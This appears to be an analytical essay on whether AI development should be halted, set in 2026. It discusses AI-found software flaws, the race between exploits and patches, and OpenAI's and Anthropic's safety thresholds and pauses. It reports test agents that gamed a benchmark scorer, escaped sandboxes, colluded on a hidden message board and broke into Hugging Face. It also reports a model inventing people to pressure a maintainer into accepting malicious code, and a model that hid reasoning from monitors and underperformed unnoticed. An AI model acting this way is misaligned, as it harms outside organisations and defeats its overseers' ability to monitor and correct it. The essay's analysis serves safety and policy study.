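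Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that AI development should slow down, but that pausing it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei heads a company that sells AI models, so he has an interest in continuing to build them.

Supporters of a halt can reply that it wouldn't take any existing model away from defenders. Mozilla could have kept using Mythos even if Anthropic had never trained another model. Defenders could also download any open-weight model that overtook Mythos, but attackers could too, so defenders would lose their head start.

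The patching figures support this reply for open-source software. Anthropic has tens of thousands of candidate vulnerabilities waiting for review, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. A better model would mostly add to the queue. It might find flaws that are more dangerous, but maintainers, who already have trouble keeping up, would have to fix those first.

The reply is weaker where a better model could speed up patching. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could move faster because they were fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. A halt would delay a successor that could reduce the backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities by writing reliable patches and filtering out false reports.

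Anthropic's own systems are a partial test of these arguments. The company delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, and in the same essay Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes the passage where he called this number representative of what AI was finding across the industry.

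This shows that a company doesn't need its next model to fix a large number of flaws. But Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and reported the fixes that month, so most of the fixing probably came before the delay. The passage doesn't break the issues down by severity, and many may have been minor. Anthropic could also use its best models and its own staff, unlike a volunteer maintaining an open-source library. A delay of at least six weeks is also weak evidence about a halt lasting years, during which attackers' models might keep improving.

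### The PHP flaws

Just under 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use the programming language PHP, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that in August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP during an audit that OpenAI paid for. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. They had been in the code for more than a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws*.

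OpenAI led a group of researchers and security companies that helped PHP's developers for two months, according to KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*. The group kept the flaws secret while the developers prepared a fix. But on Tuesday 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video showing how the attack worked. The PHP Foundation then moved the fix's release from Thursday to Wednesday morning. By then, someone had posted code online that they claimed could exploit the flaws on any server.

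If the ferry company's ticket website ran on PHP, its staff had to install the fix immediately, stop selling tickets online, or risk an attack. The US National Security Agency and the FBI told organisations to take vulnerable systems offline if they couldn't update them at once. France's cybersecurity agency asked local authorities to do so, and the Paris police site went down. The Dutch government's portal and several hospital websites in the Netherlands were also affected.

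Many of the shutdowns were precautions, so the outages don't show how many websites attackers got into. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, says hackers were exploiting the flaws. NDTV Profit, also relying on Reuters, more cautiously reports early signs of attacks at some companies.

The case shows how valuable AI can be to defenders. The fix was almost ready when the details leaked, because defenders had known about the flaws for two months. OpenAI said AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did. If a criminal had found them first, website owners might have learned of the problem from the attacks, with no patch to install.

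GPT-5.6 Sol already existed in August, so a halt then wouldn't have prevented the discovery. A halt a year earlier might have, because the model wouldn't have existed to run the audit. The harm to defenders therefore depends partly on when a halt starts. A low capability threshold could stop training before models are good enough to find such flaws, while a high one would leave defenders with models that can.

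But a model that was better at finding flaws wouldn't have made the last stage any easier. Even with OpenAI's help, preparing the fix took about two months, and then the owners of a very large number of websites still had to install it.

### Exploits against patches

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on which side finishes first. Attackers have to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. Users are exposed if the exploit is ready before they have installed the patch.

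While a flaw is secret, the attacker has to find it independently. Suppose there is a constant chance *p* each month that some attacker does so, and that it takes *T* months before users have installed the patch. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw first is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

The figures in this table are invented.

| Attackers' monthly chance of finding the flaw | Time until users install the patch | Chance that attackers find it first |
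|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | 6% |
| 10% | 6 months | 47% |
| 10% | 2 months | 19% |
| 10% | 2 weeks | About 5% |

If AI makes attackers ten times as likely to find a flaw each month, defenders have to patch roughly ten times as fast to keep the risk the same. Cutting the time to patch from six months to two isn't enough, because that is only a threefold improvement.

Nobody knows the value of *p*, but researchers using AI do find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security firm AISLE had found and fixed it well before Anthropic reported it. The Korea Times reports that the security firm Wiz found the PHP flaws a few weeks after Calif did, but NDTV Profit reports that each firm found a different flaw,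 which would make that case weaker evidence. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models probably can too.

Once the details of a flaw are public, attackers no longer have to search for it. Even a patch can reveal a flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos can write exploits for flaws that are publicly known but not yet widely patched. According to Hindustan Times, security experts told CNBC that hackers can now find and exploit vulnerabilities within hours, when it once took them weeks or months.

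Patching is much slower. Anthropic reported in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can include only patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 Anthropic had reported in those categories. The convention is to withhold details until about 45 days after a patch so that users have time to install it, but this gives little protection if an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch in a day.

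Defenders can sometimes use one change to protect users from many flaws, including flaws that nobody has found yet. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with shared templates in a more privileged part of the browser. Mozilla locked those templates, and its AI models later tried the same attack many times and failed.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, because developers will use the models to find flaws before releasing new code. They think attackers might have the advantage during the transition if companies release models carelessly. The disagreement about a halt is largely about how to get through that transition.

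Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. If AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag also holds for finding zero-days, attackers could expect to download a comparable model between early August and early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. A halt by Anthropic alone wouldn't have given maintainers more time, because open-weight developers would still have caught up with Mythos on the same schedule. A halt that also bound those developers could have given maintainers more time if it had started before open-weight models reached that level.

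## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software, and no one had told them to attack another company. The argument for a halt that gives defenders more time is based on the assumption that the attackers are people who get hold of a model, which was not true in this attack.

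The test, ExploitGym, gives a program with a known vulnerability to an agent, which is a copy of a model that uses tools to work through a task. The agent has to exploit the vulnerability and retrieve a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI ran the models without many of the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to see the models' full ability.

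### From a message board to another company's servers

The trouble started two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal service shared by many agents, asking them for the file. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission.

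An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the on-call responders advised them that stopping it wasn't necessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The leaders handling the crash didn't know about the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

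| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again |
| 9 | An agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform |
| 10 | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face access keys on the public internet and shared them |
| 11 | Agents exploited zero-days in Hugging Face's systems and ran their own code on its servers |
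| 12 | Agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained some internal data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. They went from access to one server to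 administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI learned of its own role only after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and taken over a group of research computers. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

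### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online and rarely gave up on impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of them were impossible because the test's designers had mistakenly included vulnerabilities that couldn't be exploited.

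METR concludes, more specifically, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing and they could have submitted the flags they already had.

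OpenAI describes the same mistake in its own account, so the two reports differ mostly in emphasis. That difference matters for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them.

METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined because they expected it to help the group. One agent called the use of the leaked keys "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents' written reasoning doesn't support Fortune's (2026) suggestion that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report on the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least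 four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

METR's investigation was only partly independent. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

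OpenAI investigated and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common in a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI says training reinforced the probing, which would mean that more training was making the problem worse. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are useful qualities in an assistant.

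### An attack from below the threshold

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating an exploit, and others copied small amounts of private data.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below Critical, according to SecurityWeek. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI first described the research model as "even more capable". OpenAI later called it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which refers to size rather than ability. Astra became the first model rated Critical in September, so the research model hadn't received that rating either. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but a different research model from Astra's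 family took control of part of OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

OpenAI's rule for halting development at the Critical threshold didn't apply to the models that carried out the attack. OpenAI paused some training afterwards because of the attack, not because of a Critical rating for either model.

OpenAI may have rated the models too low. Its technical report says the attack showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the Critical condition about end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. These agents hadn't even received a high-level goal to attack Hugging Face. But they started with access keys that anyone could have found, and OpenAI's rule doesn't specify whether a company like Hugging Face counts as a hardened target.

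OpenAI's threshold also describes what "the model" can do, while hundreds of copies carried out the attack together, sharing their discoveries. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own attempts at the test. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time could therefore rate a model below the threshold even if a large group of its copies would exceed it.

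Even if the ratings were correct, a model could do serious damage without defeating hardened targets. Most organisations are easier to attack, including the ferry company with a default password on its suppliers' website. A lower threshold would cover more of these attacks, but it would also harm defenders more.

The attack also came from the kind of test a cyber trigger relies on, a problem that lowering the threshold wouldn't solve. To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, an evaluator removes safeguards and gives it hard targets. A rule that requires more of these tests also needs to specify how to contain them.

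### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic had a similar problem, disclosing at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. According to The Next Web, Irregular accidentally gave an OpenAI model internet access during a test, and the model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

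The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

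AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't finish the task without going out of scope. The software developer Willison (2026) found the result unsurprising under these conditions. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents mistook the real internet for part of the exercise.

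All of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%), so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, out of 43 (21%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. The gap between the models is less reliable than it looks because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others to use, and later agents found them.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

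A model's capability is what it can do when someone asks it to and gives it suitable tools. Its tendency is how often it does something nobody asked for under particular conditions. Suppose a ferry company asks a model to finish a sales report, and one file is missing. A model with great hacking ability might report that the file is missing, while a weaker model might try to break into the server of the company's payment provider to get it.

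In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software the target depends on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The models were given hard challenges and what looked like internet access, but other AI models simulated the results of all their actions, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

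OpenAI's own tests point to the opposite conclusion. In one, OpenAI added decoy targets to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of doing its task. In another, it simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and counted how often a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour.

| Test | What the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
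|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's decoy test | Tests in which the model tried to reach a decoy | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Flags for serious misalignment | 73 | 34 |
| AISI's simulation | Runs with a completed, unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in the first two tests but much more dangerous in the third. One possible reason is that OpenAI designed the decoy test after studying the Hugging Face attack and had trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope. That training may not carry over to a less familiar situation. AISI also counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater hacking skill rather than more attempts. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a simulation, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation of its own results.

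These results show how hard it would be to base a law on a model's tendency to attack, because the same model can behave very differently when the conditions change. After the July attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A regulator would have to decide which conditions count, and a developer could train its model to behave well under exactly those conditions.

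Rare behaviour is also expensive to measure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Suppose each of 30,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without an attack. At the $85 AISI paid for a full attempt at The Last Ones, those runs would cost about $2.6 million. The real agents weren't independent, since one agent could recruit hundreds of others with a message.

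A cyber trigger can't replace capability with a model's tendency to attack unasked, because a capable model without that tendency is still dangerous if a criminal uses it. But the July attack is a good reason to add tendency as a second condition, at a lower level of capability. A rule could require a developer to stop training when a model with High cyber capability breaks out of its sandbox or attacks a real system, and to find the cause before continuing.

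Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop by 5 July at the latest, when its staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers six days later. Stopping only the tests might not have been enough, because the research model had gone through training while the first message board was in use. OpenAI has since adopted a narrower rule. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity concerned unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

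The condition would need a minimum severity. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a rule that stopped training whenever an agent broke an instruction would stop it almost continuously. An attack on an outside organisation is a clearer threshold, but a rule based on it would have stopped training too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

A rule based on incidents also gives developers a reason not to look for them. OpenAI invited METR in, and METR says it knew while writing its report that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from doing the same. If an incident could halt training, a company that monitored its agents closely would face more halts than one that didn't, unless the law also required monitoring and let outsiders check the records.

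## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra pause

OpenAI already had a rule for stopping development based on what a model can do, even if the model has not attacked anyone. Less than four weeks after Hugging Face cut the agents off, OpenAI concluded that the rule might apply to Astra, a model it was preparing to release.

### The threshold and the halt clause

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human intervention, zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into functional exploits. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has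 "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

High, the level below Critical, covers a model that automates complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI can keep training a High model if its security is good enough. It needs further safeguards only before releasing the model or using it on a large scale inside the company.

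OpenAI reserves Critical for a kind of threat "with no ready precedent" that could cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that froze a ferry company's ticket sales would fall far short of that. OpenAI has in mind someone who uses a model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

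The first version of the rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set a higher bar for zero-days and worded the response differently.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day condition | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Attack condition | Novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same |
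| Response to Critical | Develop the model further only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "high" | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Work exempt from the stop | Work that improves safety | None mentioned |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits | Only where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |

The new zero-day condition is easier to meet. The 2023 version required a model to be able to exploit all software, which nobody could demonstrate because there would always be another program to test. A model that broke into every major browser but failed on one obscure file converter would not have met it. OpenAI's 2025 explanation of the danger still refers to exploits "for all software", which seems to be left over from the earlier wording.

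In the earlier version, OpenAI (2023) promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model reached Critical. It also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't start Critical-level attacks unless someone explicitly told it to. The 2025 clause sounds stricter because it starts with a halt, but a written standard could be enough to end the halt.

Critics noticed these problems before OpenAI had a model the clause might apply to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high" and notes that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds of 2023 seemed too high, and that the rules would work only if OpenAI honoured their spirit. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had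 no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Two reasons to stop

The pauses of summer 2026 had two causes, which are easy to confuse because OpenAI discussed them together.

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) likewise links that pause to the attack. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had also deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

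The other cause was Astra itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company had concluded this the night before, based on expert opinions and test results from the previous few days. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

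On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September, and began releasing it on 3 September. The table also includes a later pause in September, which had a different cause.

| What stopped | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face attack | Case by case |
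| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and the Astra finding | 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | The Astra finding | As each piece of work met the standard |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet in September | 1 October, after 11 days |

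The two-week pause is therefore poor evidence that a capability threshold can stop training. OpenAI would have had the same reason to secure its research systems even if Astra had been mediocre at hacking. The hold on the largest run is harder to interpret because OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for slowing down, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the Astra finding alone would have been enough to justify the hold.

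### What Astra did in the tests

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI assembled a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the component that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

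Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, neither of which OpenAI names. In the browser, Astra found new flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. An attacker with both exploits might be able to take full control of a computer running both products just by getting someone to open a malicious page.

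This is strong evidence of expert-level discovery, but it doesn't settle whether Astra met the threshold as written. OpenAI describes successes against one browser, one operating system and V8, which is part of a browser. It doesn't report how many other systems the experts tried or how often Astra failed, so readers can't judge whether the model succeeded against "many" systems. OpenAI also says that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than the threshold's "without human intervention" because a person could still choose the target and occasionally correct the model.

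OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two conditions Astra met. Most of its published evidence concerns zero-days. Later evidence from outsiders is mixed. In Irregular's tests, Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's results on Zero Energy support the condition about complete attacks, although nobody was defending that network.

A stricter reading of the Critical threshold could have put Astra at High instead. Its exploits would have fallen far short of the "all software projects" in the 2023 wording of Critical. They closely match that version's description of High, which covered valuable exploits against hardened targets without human intervention. The new wording may therefore have changed the rating, and OpenAI chose the one that put more obligations on itself.

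### Did OpenAI halt development?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz sums up a Critical rating as "do not train further". Ideally, he adds, the developer would go back to an earlier checkpoint, or delete the model if necessary. On that reading, OpenAI should have stopped training Astra by 1 September. It arguably should have stopped on 7 August, because the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical.

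In mid-August, OpenAI paused a "significant number" of Astra workloads but let training and evaluations continue where they met the new requirements. On 28 August, it restarted a large run for future versions of Astra, which it declared Critical four days later. At that point, it was still holding back only some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's own reading of the halt clause is harder to establish, because none of its three posts about the pause and Astra between 7 August and 1 September mentions it. In the first, OpenAI wrote of taking steps so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", which implies that development will continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that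 the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment".

OpenAI therefore seems to have treated the clause as a ban on work without safeguards. This reading fits the parts of the framework that require safeguards during development. It is much harder to reconcile with the instruction to "halt further development", which doesn't make an exception for work with safeguards.

OpenAI could also argue that the halt clause never took effect. It declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so it never had a model it rated Critical without safeguards it considered adequate. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and it made its suspicion public within a day. But a company that controls both decisions can leave a model at "cannot rule out" until the safeguards are ready. A legal trigger could prevent this by starting the halt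 when the developer can no longer rule out the capability.

In some ways, OpenAI acted more as the 2023 version required. It moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, and it used smaller-scale training to check how models behaved, much as the old exemption for safety work would have allowed. Such an exemption is hard to avoid, because a developer can't tell whether its safeguards work without running the model. But training a model to study its behaviour can also make it more capable.

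OpenAI did worse on preparation. In 2023 it had promised to have safeguards in place before a model reached Critical, and in 2025 it expected to have updated the framework by then. When Astra's results came in, many of its research systems didn't meet the security standard it now considered necessary, and it hadn't published an updated framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the 2025 version for hardly mentioning forecasting, which was supposed to give the company time to prepare.

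OpenAI reported that the summer's restrictions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. The safeguards can also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including defensive security work. The standard version of Astra refuses even to write demonstration exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and at first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities.

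### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI decided this itself. It wrote on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and named no outside body that had approved the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected to this kind of wording because the company never specified how certain it had to be. It also predicted that OpenAI's leadership would get its way whatever the Safety Advisory Group or the board thought. The August events don't test that prediction, because OpenAI's posts don't report what the group advised.

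The 2023 version made a dedicated preparedness team responsible for running the evaluations and reporting on them every month. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI disbanded the team shortly before deciding whether it had its first Critical model.

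OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs its other defences, such as filters and account monitoring.

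OpenAI also relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and Astra is a step backwards in this respect. According to the system card, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without getting caught and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if the model can also hide bad behaviour.

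Outsiders could check some of this. AISI tested a version of Astra before its release, and Irregular tested the model's hacking ability, but testing a model doesn't reveal whether a company has stopped a training run. METR and Redwood Research came closer to checking that by reviewing OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

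OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they reported in October. The review took place earlier in 2026, so it isn't clear whether this gap in the monitoring still existed when OpenAI restarted its largest run.

### The September pause

In September, a research model used an error in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the sandbox had failed again.

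OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause seems to have been broader than the summer one. OpenAI stopped because a model had escaped, much as it would under a trigger based on a model's tendency to attack or break out, and it didn't attribute the pause to any capability threshold.

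During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents succeeded. They used configuration errors and zero-days in open-source software to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, and could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to. OpenAI had stopped training its models but could still use them to look for flaws, so the pause also helped outside defenders.

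According to OpenAI, none of the ways onto the internet that it found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or easy to detect. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without live internet access. The public learned of this, and of what the agents had found, when OpenAI announced it three weeks later, on 23 October.

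OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI cited it as a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a delayed release and not a halt. By 1 December, AISI had already tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

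OpenAI's rules are still unsettled. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version since. In November, it wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. It has released a model that it rates Critical and continues to train others, although its published rule for such models still requires it to halt.

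## Anthropic's training delay and proposed US law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next frontier model. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay didn't follow an attack or an escape. In the essay, Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would let the US government block a company from training a model.

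### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting time to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research inside the company continues. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

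Anthropic is also keeping new frontier models off general sale for now. It found that its classifiers for catching misuse weren't good enough for more capable models, and it wants to improve them first. The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

Some press reports mix up the two main measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six-week delay to the model's public release, although he also quotes the passage about classifiers. In the essay, the delay applies only to the start of pretraining. Anthropic didn't stop a training run that was already under way.

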